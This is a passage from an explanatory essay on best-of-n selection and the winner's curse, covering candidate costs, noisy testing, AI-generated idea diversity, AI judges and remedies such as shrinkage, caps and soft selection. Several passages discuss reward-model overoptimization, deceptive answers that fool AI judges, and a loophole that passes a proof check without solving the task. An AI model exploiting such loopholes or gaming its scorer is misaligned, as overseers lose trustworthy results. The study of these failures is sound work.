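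s / (n √(2 ln n)).

Setting this equal to c gives

n ≈ s / (c √(2 ln n)).

The square root changes very slowly, so the best n grows almost in proportion to 1/c and has no upper limit. In practice, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the best n by about eight.

When errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a much lighter tail, the best n never exceeds the peak count, however cheap candidates become. In the earlier example with t-distributed errors and a peak count of 11, a twelfth candidate would lower the expected true value of the chosen candidate even if it were free.

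A rare fault has the same effect and makes the arithmetic easier. The table compares two pools. In the first, true values are normally distributed and scores are exact. The second is the same, except that one candidate in a thousand is faulty and outscores every sound one despite being only of average quality. Losses are in standard deviations of true value.

| Cost per candidate | Best n, exact scores | Best n, one candidate in 1,000 faulty |
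|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.001 | about 320 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | about 2,700 | about 130 |
| 0 | no limit | about 130 |

At a cost of 0.1 per candidate, the best number of candidates is six for both pools, so the firm doesn't need to know which kind of pool it has. At a cost of 0.0001, a firm that overlooks the fault will generate 2,700 candidates, and its winner's expected lead will be 0.24 instead of 2.28. Candidates used to cost so much that most searches were too small for the difference between the pools to matter.

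### Cost, tails and total spending

Companies faced a similar choice long before language models, because a prototype of a new product costs money to build and test. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) treat such testing as a search for the most profitable design, with profits that follow extreme-value distributions. They find that the effect of cheaper tests on profits, the number of concepts tested and total spending depends on the shape of the profit distribution's tail and the ratio of the distribution's scale to the cost of a test.

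Extreme-value distributions are convenient here because the largest of n draws follows a distribution of the same shape as a single draw. With a Gumbel distribution of scale b, the largest of n draws averages exactly b ln n more than a single draw, so one more concept raises the expected maximum by about b/n. If tests reveal profits exactly and each costs c, the best number of concepts to test is about b/c, and total spending is about b regardless of c.

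If profits follow a Fréchet distribution with tail index a, the expected maximum grows like n^(1/a), and the best n is proportional to c^(−a/(a−1)). If profits have an upper limit and follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1, the gap between the expected maximum and that limit shrinks like 1/n, and the best n is proportional to 1/√c. The next table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in cost.

| Distribution of profits | Number of concepts | Total spending |
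|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1 (bounded) | 3.2 times as many | falls by about two thirds |
| Gumbel | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| Fréchet, a = 3 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |
| Fréchet, a = 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

Results for normally distributed true values fall between the first two rows. As the cost per candidate drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, total spending on candidates falls from about 0.40 to 0.27 standard deviations of true value. Cheaper candidates therefore justify a larger total budget only when a few concepts have exceptionally high true values.

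The firm will badly miscalculate if it mistakes heavy-tailed errors for heavy-tailed profits, and it cannot distinguish the two from scores alone. After seeing a few enormous scores, it might conclude that the last row applied and spend ten times as much, when it should have stopped at the peak count.

### What an idea costs

Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023), in *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, measured how much a language model lowers the cost of a candidate. One person using GPT-4 produced 200 ideas for student products in about 15 minutes, or 800 an hour. If a professional's time costs $500 an hour, each idea costs about $0.63, compared with roughly $25 for a person working alone, who produces about 20 ideas an hour. Using the model cost about $20 for 800 ideas, or 2.5 cents each, so even in 2023 most of the remaining cost was human time.

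Suppose the kettle firm's pages cost the same as these ideas, and selling one more kettle per hundred visitors is worth $10,000 over the life of a page. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the pages' true sales and 0.4 for the test errors, s is 0.18 kettles per hundred visitors, or $1,800. The best number of pages is then about 30 if each costs $25 and about 830 if each costs $0.63. At the lower price, the firm would spend about $520 on writing instead of $750, and its expected gain from choosing among the pages would rise from $3,700 to $5,700.

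These figures assume that the firm can test 830 pages as precisely as 30. Keeping the error to 0.4 kettles per hundred visitors takes about 3,000 visitors per page, so the firm would need 90,000 visitors to test 30 pages and 2.5 million to test 830.

Model prices have fallen a great deal since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time, by 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. The price of answering test questions is only a rough guide to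 the price of writing a good product page.

If the cost of a candidate did fall 13-fold a year, the best n under normal errors would rise about tenfold a year. A firm that started with 40 candidates would want about 400 after one year and 4,400 after two. The winner's expected lead would rise by 37 per cent in the first year and 23 per cent in the second, but to keep its errors the same size, the firm would need about 110 times as much testing by the end of the second year. A reader commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye argues that the cost of finished work includes checking it, and that this part probably falls much more slowly.

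Girotra and colleagues suggested that the critical task might shift from generating ideas to evaluating and selecting them. They cite earlier research in which no individual, expert or novice, was particularly good at estimating an idea's value, but the average answer of about 15 potential customers was reliable. At 15 ratings per idea, one hour's output of 800 ideas needs 12,000 ratings. Each respondent in their own survey rated about 40 ideas, so 12,000 ratings would require about 300 respondents.

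### The same tests spread over more candidates

Now suppose that candidates are free but the firm has a fixed number of visitors and splits them equally among n pages. Doubling the number of pages halves the visitors per page, so the error variance is proportional to n. Take

Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = n/100,

which makes errors as variable as true values at 100 candidates. The winner's expected lead in true value is then

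m(n) / √(1 + n/100),

and the overestimate is n/100 times as large.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected true value | Overestimate | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 38 | 3.85 |

The winner's true value peaks at about 52 candidates, even though the errors are normally distributed and candidates cost nothing. Beyond the peak, the pool still gains better candidates, but the tests become too noisy to find them. For very large n, the winner's lead over the average candidate shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n), so the winner's true value falls back toward average, as it does with heavy-tailed errors. The winning score keeps rising, so a manager who judged the search by that score would much prefer 10,000 candidates to 50.

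The firm can avoid this decline by leaving the surplus candidates untested, though it then gains nothing from them. It also doesn't need to find the peak exactly, because any number from 25 to 100 gives a result within 5 per cent of the best.

Testing with ten times as many visitors raises the best number of candidates from 52 to about 290 and the winner's expected true value from 1.84 to 2.52. The firm gains nothing from ten times as many candidates if the number of visitors stays the same, so once candidates are free, it can improve its choice only by measuring them better.

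The kettle firm tests forty pages with 3,000 visitors each, or about 120,000 in all. Splitting that traffic among about twenty pages instead would raise the expected gain slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41 kettles per hundred visitors. If the firm split it among 830 pages, each would get about 145 visitors and the expected gain would fall to about 0.16. The winning page would then appear to sell around 11 kettles per hundred visitors when it really sold about 5.

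A firm can test more efficiently than with an equal split by saving most of its traffic for re-testing the finalists. Thin testing also does better when a few true values are enormous, meaning that their distribution has a tail index below 3, the cut-off Azevedo and colleagues found.

### Choosing one idea or keeping every good one

Netflix's experiments, by contrast, seem to favor testing more ideas. Sudijono and colleagues calculated how a company with 250 million users available for tests should divide them among ideas, using normal distributions fitted to Netflix's results. If tests cost nothing, the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude above current practice, with far fewer users in each. Adding a fixed cost per test lowered the best number, but it was still at least several times current practice in every case they tried.

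The difference is that the company in the main Netflix model ships every idea whose expected true value, given its score, is above zero, while the kettle firm can publish only one page for its kettle.

The example with the fixed testing budget shows how much this matters. Suppose that true values still have a standard deviation of 1, but that the average idea is slightly harmful, with a mean μ of −0.1. In these units, the formula that Sudijono and colleagues use for the expected gain from testing one idea becomes

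φ(μ√v)/√v + μ Φ(μ√v), with v = 1 + n/100.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Multiplying by n gives the total gain from shipping every promising idea.

| Ideas tested (n) | True value if only the top scorer ships | Total true value if every promising idea ships |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 77 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 99 |
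| 10,000 | 0.3 | 82 |

With the same ideas and testing budget, a firm that picks one winner does best with about 52 tests, while a firm that ships everything promising does best with about 4,000. A very noisy test is a poor way to find the single best idea among thousands, but it still makes each decision to ship slightly better than a guess, and these small gains accumulate over thousands of decisions.

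Sudijono and colleagues also consider the case where only one of the ideas can ship. Their simulated curves rise and then fall as the number of tests grows, and the best number is much smaller than in the main model. They again explain that more tests help catch very good ideas, but too many make each result so noisy that the winner's curse takes over.

For this case they offer an approximation to the winner's expected true value. Let τ² be the variance of true values, σ² the variance of one user's outcome and N the total number of users. With a factor of τ² that the printed formula omits, the approximation is

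μ + τ² √(2 ln n / (τ² + σ²n/N)).

With τ = 1 and σ²/N = 1/100, this is the split-budget formula with √(2 ln n) in place of m(n). The square root overstates the normal maximum, so the approximation peaks at 38 candidates instead of 52. A firm that generated 38 candidates would lose less than one per cent of the attainable value.

A company that ships every promising idea should also demand less evidence for each. The p-value is the chance that an idea with no effect would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. At Netflix, the best threshold for it was closer to 0.5 than to the usual 0.05. In the worst cases of a simulated example, a company using the usual threshold would miss nearly 80 per cent of the returns. The 0.05 threshold would be right if putting an idea into practice cost about nine times the size of the average idea's effect, or if the company weighed losses about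 60 times as heavily as gains. That cost might be realistic for some ideas, since at Netflix it is roughly a year's work for several engineers.

The advice to test far more ideas assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. Sudijono and colleagues warn that average quality may decline as a programme generates many more ideas. A related problem is repetition, which is easy to see in the output of language models.

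### Many candidates, few different ideas

*The Novelty Problem*, an essay on AI-generated ideas, describes how a team led by Si had a model write 4,000 research ideas on each topic. Only 200 per topic were distinct, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the model continued. If the ideas' true values are normally distributed and scored without error, the best of 4,000 distinct ideas is expected to be 3.62 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 for the best of 200.

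Duplicates do more damage when testing is scarce. In the example where Var(X) is n/100, suppose 4,000 candidates consist of 200 ideas with twenty copies each. Testing each copy separately yields a winner worth about 0.57. Merging the copies first gives each idea twenty times as much testing and raises the winner's value to 1.59. Merging duplicates can therefore help more than enlarging the pool, although real near-duplicates may differ in ways that matter.

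*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from GPT-4 with 200 from business students. The study converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the ideas within each pool were. A similarity of 1 means that two ideas have the same meaning by this measure, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and at least 0.41 among GPT-4's.

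In later tests they reported diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity. The method of generation made a large difference.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 0.77 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.58 |
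| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.45 |

Fresh sessions gave the most repetitive ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate sessions all sample from the same distribution, which training has narrowed towards typical answers. This matters for best-of-n, which normally draws each output without showing the model the earlier ones. Within one session, a model can avoid repeating ideas already in its context, but these candidates are not independent, so the formula for n independent candidates is only approximate.

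Asking the model to be bold failed because many of the revised ideas ended up with the same features, particularly scents. Personas such as a nursing student on night shifts worked better because they gave the model different starting points.

Generating more ideas helps somewhat. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased a pool of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell by only about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. They stress that the decline had not levelled off. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from the nearest AI idea.

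Similar ideas are a problem for selection mainly if their true values are also similar. Suppose true values and errors both have a variance of 1, and clustering halves the variance of true values. Then s falls from 0.71 to 0.41, so the expected gain from any given number of candidates falls by 42 per cent. The loss is large because true values vary less and the score also becomes a worse guide to them.

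The evidence that repetition makes a model's best idea worse is weak. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4 repeated itself more than the students did, but potential buyers rated its ideas higher on average, and the ratings varied about as much as those of the students' ideas. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. Each rating averaged only about 20 people's responses, so noise could hide a difference in the spread of true values. Noise would also inflate the ratings of the top ideas from both sources.

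### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Large numbers of candidates strain human judges as well as testing budgets. According to De Freitas and colleagues, evaluators with too many ideas to read fall back on mental shortcuts that count against unusual ones. These errors are metric bias rather than noise, so asking the same overloaded panel again would not remove them. If the best candidates are often unusual, the bias grows with n just when a larger pool should be most useful.

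De Freitas and colleagues also warn that fluent AI writing can raise an idea's score regardless of its quality. Terwiesch and colleagues found little sign of this when they had a model rewrite the 200 student ideas in GPT-4's style. The average rating rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The upper end of the statistical interval was 2.3 points, below the 6 to 9 point gap between the students' ideas and GPT-4's. However, the students were trained in pitching, so rewriting might help less skilled writers more.

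An obvious response is to have AI evaluate the candidates too. AI judges are cheap enough to score every candidate many times, which reduces noise but not the errors that the judges share. Iyengar shows that, in a large enough search, taking a majority vote among more judges makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

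Suppose that half of all answers are right and that each judge accepts a right answer 90 per cent of the time. Three in ten wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts these 80 per cent of the time. Judges always reject the other wrong answers. With one judge, 79 per cent of accepted answers are right. With a very large panel, the share falls to 77 per cent, because the panel accepts every right answer but also every deceptive one.

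Judges that take little compute are much less risky in small searches. Iyengar proves that wrongly accepted answers lower the success rate by at most the judge's average false-acceptance rate times the number of candidates. If a judge wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a hundred, the loss with five candidates is at most five percentage points. With a hundred candidates, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing.

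The best way to divide a budget between generating and checking therefore depends on the task, the models and the judge. Iyengar estimated the relevant error rates from a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, then used those rates to plan larger searches on new tasks. Across several benchmarks, these plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

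Such planning requires some reliable measurements of true value. For new products, De Freitas and colleagues recommend training AI evaluators on what happened after launch instead of on past screening decisions, because training on those decisions would reproduce the old panel's biases. A company gets launch results only for the ideas it launches, and it has to wait for customers to respond.

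## Ways to correct the estimate or limit the search

Someone who knows that winning scores are too high can lower the estimate, measure the finalists again, generate fewer candidates, choose less greedily, or replace the score with an exact check. These remedies need different information, and most remove only part of the error.

### Shrinking the score

When true values and errors are independent and normal, and the errors average zero, a chooser can correct the forecast for a candidate by replacing its score s with the expected true value at that score:

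E[V | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where μ is the average true value. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage and the corrected figure the posterior mean. The kettle firm's winner among forty varied pages scores 6.08 on average. The share of its lead that is real is 36 per cent, so the corrected forecast is 5.39 kettles per hundred visitors, which is what such winners really sell on average.

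If every score has the same error variance, shrinkage leaves the candidates in the same order, so the firm publishes the same page but orders fewer kettles. If the variances differ, shrinkage can change which page the firm should choose. Suppose one page scores 6.08 with an error standard deviation of 0.4, and a second page with far more visitors scores 5.6 with an error standard deviation of 0.1. Their posterior means are 5.39 and 5.54, so the firm should publish the second page.

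*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's work, gives a short proof that choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean removes the average overestimate. A candidate's posterior mean is by definition its average true value given the scores, so the estimate matches the true value on average, whichever candidate the chooser picks. The same argument shows that the candidate with the highest posterior mean is at least as good on average as the one with the highest score.

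The proof assumes that the chooser knows how true values vary. If the kettle firm thinks their standard deviation is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, it will forecast 5.75 for the winner, and about half of the overestimate will remain. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. One way to estimate them is to take the variance of the scores, subtract the variance of the test noise, which the firm knows, and treat the rest as variation in true value. With forty pages the estimate is rough, and one standard error either way puts true variation's share of the score variance anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent. With 10,000 pages tested equally well, the estimate would be precise.

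This method does not correct for metric bias, because the subtraction counts all lasting differences between pages as true value. Suppose that half of the error variance in the kettle test is noise and half is metric bias. The firm would then shrink the winner's forecast only to 5.73, again leaving half of the overestimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2025) reports that a more elaborate form of shrinkage performed well in simulations even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were false. However, no form of shrinkage can separate bias from value using the scores alone.

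Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no probability distributions. The chooser sets a lowest acceptable value and calculates how far each option's estimate could be wrong before the option fell below it. Dividing that amount by the estimate's error scale gives a margin, and the chooser picks the option with the largest one. If the kettle firm needs sales of at least 5.3, the page that scored 6.08 has a margin of 1.95 error units and the page that scored 5.6 has a margin of 3, so the firm picks the second. If it needs 5.58, the margins are 1.25 and 0.2, and it picks the first. With equal error scales, the method always picks the top scorer. It does not adjust for the number of candidates or correct the forecast.

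### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

With normal errors of equal variance, the posterior mean never falls as the score rises. According to *Whether or Where?*, its slope is Var(V | S = s)/Var(X), which is never negative. With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can lower the posterior mean. In the earlier example with t-distributed errors, where half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the posterior mean peaks at 0.76 for a score of 2.3 and falls to 0.60 for a score of 10.

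Someone who knows these distributions should therefore choose a candidate with a score close to 2.3 over one with a higher score. In a pool of 1,000, such a candidate is good 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the top scorer. Adding candidates then does no harm, because any with suspiciously high scores can be ignored.

The chooser must know the tail of the error distribution, which is difficult because a thousand scores provide little information about it. The chooser also can't tell from those scores whether an extreme one comes from error or from true value. If the chooser wrongly assumes that the errors are normal but uses the correct variance, the shrinkage formula forecasts a value of 2.8 for a candidate with a score of 30, even though the true average at that score is 0.53 and no candidate is worth more than 1. The formula also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the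 chooser still takes the top scorer.

### Measuring the finalists again

Retesting the winning page on new visitors corrects the estimate without any assumptions about distributions. Luck in the first test helped decide which page won, but it doesn't affect the second test. If the test is unbiased, the second score equals the page's true value on average.

The kettle firm could instead hold back half of its original visitors for the second measurement, but the scores it chose from would then be noisier, and its expected gain would fall from 0.39 to 0.30 kettles per hundred visitors. Running the first test in full and then showing the winning page to another 3,000 visitors works better, and adds only 2.5 per cent to the traffic.

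Retesting several finalists can improve both the choice and the forecast, but publishing the page that scores best in the second test introduces selection error again. If five finalists are equally good and the second test has an error standard deviation of 0.2, the highest new score will be 0.23 too high on average. An unbiased forecast then requires a third test.

Retesting does not reduce metric bias. If bias makes up half of the error variance, then half of the original overestimate, or about 0.35 kettles, remains no matter how many new visitors are tested. The problem is often worse for AI outputs because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring the finalists with the same model removes none of the overestimate. The second measurement has to come from a source with different errors, such as a person or a set of hidden tests.

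### Correcting the winner without new data

Sometimes a fresh test is impossible, for example when a charity's fundraising campaign is over. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows how to correct the winner's estimate using the original data, without making assumptions about how true values vary.

Their basic method relies on the winner having scored higher than the runner-up. If the scores have independent normal errors, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The method estimates the winner's true value as the one that would make the observed score the median of this truncated distribution. This estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The table gives the correction, in standard deviations of the error, when all scores have the same error variance.

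| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract from the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.84 |

The correction is almost zero when there is a clear winner, but after a near tie it is so large that the estimate is practically useless. Large searches often end in near ties. With forty varied pages, the kettle firm's winning page leads by only about half a standard deviation of the error on average.

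A cruder approach widens the usual 95 per cent intervals until there is a 95 per cent chance that all of them cover their candidates' true values at once. The winner's interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its score. With forty independent scores it extends 3.22, and with 10,000 it extends 4.56. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in hybrid intervals, which stay narrow when the winner is clear and avoid the extreme widths that follow near ties.

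They applied the corrections to an experiment on matching donations, in which a donor adds to what others give. The corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the conventional interval. They also simulated the choice of neighbourhoods with high economic mobility. Shrinkage based on a normal distribution of true effects reduced the overestimates but did not remove them.

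These methods correct the estimated performance of the selected candidate but do not change which candidate is selected. They assume that the noise is approximately normal and that the test measures the right thing, so they do not correct metric bias.

### Capping the number of candidates

When a large search makes the choice worse, the simplest remedy is to consider fewer candidates. *Whether or Where?* tested a way to set that limit, using its 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. The researchers split the prompts for each pair in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. If so, they found the number of candidates that worked best on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise, they used the whole pool of 32.

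On the six pairs where high scores were misleading, the caps raised the share of correct choices by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.85 points, almost exactly what those six pairs contribute alone. The caps therefore barely changed average accuracy on the other 59 pairs, where the reward model was reliable.

For three of the six reward models (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron), though, the best number of candidates was one, so applying the cap meant not using the reward model. The procedure also needs answers already marked right or wrong, and it provides no evidence about searches of more than 32 candidates.

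Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no marked answers. As scores arrive, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as incorrect. If the lower group has the larger spread, the program calculates n*, the number of candidates at which the best incorrect score is expected to catch up with the best correct one. It stops the search once it has reached n* candidates, but never before 32.

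The reported results are for RAMO, the reward model with which accuracy fell most often. When more answers reduced accuracy, the stopping rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer answers. When more answers kept helping, the rule saved computation but did not improve accuracy, and stopping early is in principle a mistake in those cases.

The rule depends on a very uncertain estimate of n*. With 32 scores divided equally between the groups, each estimated spread has a standard error of about 18 per cent, and changing one spread by less than 10 per cent can change n* a thousandfold. The program also repeats the calculation during the search and stops the first time the condition holds, so underestimating n* by chance at any step can end a useful search. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not suit scores that are far from normally distributed or that favour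 incorrect answers on average.

### Soft best-of-n and inference-time pessimism

A chooser can also keep a large pool but rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n picks candidate i at random with a probability proportional to

e^(λS_i).

When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, inference-time pessimism, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). In the version given in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), a candidate's probability of being chosen is proportional to its score, with negative scores counted as zero.

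Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10. With λ = 1, soft best-of-n picks the answer that scores 10 99.9 per cent of the time. Inference-time pessimism picks it 62.5 per cent of the time.

Both rules come from maximising the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Using the KL divergence as the penalty gives exponential weights, while using the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare extreme outputs more heavily, gives linear weights.

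The next table applies these rules to a pool of 10,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the t errors have three degrees of freedom. Each figure is the approximate chance of picking a candidate worth 1.

| Rule | Normal errors | t errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 98% | 54% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | 73% | 54% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 2 | 88% | 54% |
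| Probability proportional to score | 73% | 69% |
| Highest posterior mean | 98% | 76% |

Soft best-of-n gives no protection against the t errors, because the exponential weight of the largest score far exceeds all the others. Linear weights help a good deal, but they lose 25 percentage points when the errors are normal. Only the posterior mean does well in both columns, and it requires the correct error distribution for each.

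Soft best-of-n becomes much safer if the chooser first replaces the scores with ranks between 0 and 1. If the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of the generator's output is faulty, ordinary best-of-n picks a faulty candidate 63 per cent of the time with 1,000 candidates. Soft best-of-n on ranks, with λ = 5 and a large pool, picks one only 0.5 per cent of the time. The drawback is that its choice ranks at about the 81st percentile on average, about the same as the best of four, however many candidates the chooser generates.

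*Whether or Where?* compared its caps with a rank-based soft rule. The soft rule gained 9.2 points on the six failing pairs, the same as the caps, but only 0.68 points across all 65. These figures imply an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59 pairs. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so any loss from caution here was small.

### Tuning the amount of caution

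The right λ depends on how reliable the score is. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets λ using a sample of outputs with known true values. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the λ at which true value and rank have zero covariance under the selection rule. At that point, a slightly stronger preference for high ranks no longer raises the expected true value. HedgeTune can also set n for ordinary best-of-n.

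One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The score equalled the true value except in the top 5 per cent, where better responses received lower scores. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the tuned λ achieved an average true value about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n. Other tests used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, which served as the standard of true quality. When quality fell in large searches, tuning λ kept it near its peak. When the score was always misleading, the best λ was zero, which means picking a response at random.

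HedgeTune needs true values for its sample, and those may be scarce or expensive. It also relies on the claim that expected true value changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. That claim is false for best-of-n in some cases, so the turning point HedgeTune finds may not be the best one.

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, adjusts caution for each prompt and needs no true values. It gives a candidate with score s the weight

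[1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

Here a smaller λ means stronger selection, the opposite of λ in soft best-of-n. The weights become exponential as α approaches 1, as in soft best-of-n, and are linear at α = 2. The method uses roughly the top √n scores to estimate how heavy the tail of the scores is, and moves α towards 2 when it looks heavy.

"Heavy" has a different meaning here. Hsu and colleagues scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the chance of a score within u of the maximum as

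P(1 − S ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

The tail is called heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score near the maximum. With κ = 2, 10 per cent of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5, only one in 10,000 do. If one answer in 10,000 scores above 0.9 because of a fault, the tail is light by this definition, and the method selects aggressively.

The experiments used three small language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined. Inference-time pessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than inference-time pessimism.

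The theory behind the method is less convincing than the experiments, because it compares upper bounds on the losses rather than the losses themselves. Yano and colleagues also point out that a heavy tail does no harm if it belongs to the correct answers. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether it does. Hsu and colleagues warn that their tail estimate is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates.

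### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A reward model is likely to be least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the size of its error determines the penalty. Training requires prompts and generated answers, but nobody has to grade the answers.

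They trained the network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then tested it on three sets of problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, along with the reward model's highest accuracy at any number of candidates.

| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Score minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
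| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage on all three sets. On the two sets the network had not seen, however, a well-chosen cap would have beaten the combined score, and picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model would have done better still. Much of the improvement therefore came from reducing the influence of a poor reward model.

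Yu and colleagues criticise inference-time pessimism as too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers alike. Their own penalty has a similar drawback when the best candidates are unusual, as an original product idea would be. It also does not correct any errors the reward model makes on familiar answers.

### Rescaling and clipping

Applying a strictly increasing transformation to all the scores, such as taking logarithms or squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1, doesn't change which candidate wins, though it may make a heavy tail look lighter. *Whether or Where?* stresses that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which these transformations preserve.

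Rescaling does matter for methods that use the size of the scores, such as soft best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It also matters when a developer adds the scores of several judges, because without rescaling, a judge that occasionally makes enormous errors can outweigh the rest.

Clipping replaces every score above some level with that level. This changes best-of-n only by creating ties. If the chooser breaks ties at random, a large search becomes a random pick from the candidates above the level. In the example with t errors, clipping at 2 keeps the chance of a good choice at about 74 per cent however large the pool, while clipping at 10 lets it fall to 58 per cent.

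With normally distributed errors, clipping scores at 2 holds the chance at 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for unclipped scores in a pool of 10,000. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to know roughly where high scores stop being informative. Clipping has no effect if the program breaks ties by the original score. Coarse grades, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, work much like clipping when many candidates receive the top grade.

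### Exact checks

Some tasks allow a check that almost never passes a wrong answer. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the check is perfect, the search fails, as Yano and colleagues note, only when every attempt does. The probability of that is

(1 − p)^n.

Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, all 1,000 attempts in a search will fail only about once in 23,000 searches. There is no overestimate to correct and no number of candidates beyond which results get worse, so it is worth producing very large numbers of candidates when they are easy to generate.

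Even a tiny error rate in a proof checker can matter when correct proofs are rarer than the checker's errors. Suppose a bug lets through one wrong proof in a million. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, 99.9 per cent of accepted proofs are sound. If only one in ten million is correct, about nine in ten accepted proofs are wrong. For a false statement, every accepted proof is wrong, and ten million attempts will almost certainly produce one. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as larger searches.

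The checked statement must also capture the goal. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, so the developer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. If such a loophole is easier to find than a real solution, most accepted answers will use it, and rechecking them against the same statement will not reveal the problem.

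An exact check settles only the property it covers. A program could verify that every kettle page states the correct price and boiling time, which would rule out some kinds of exaggeration. But thousands of pages might pass, and the firm would still have to choose among them by their sales.
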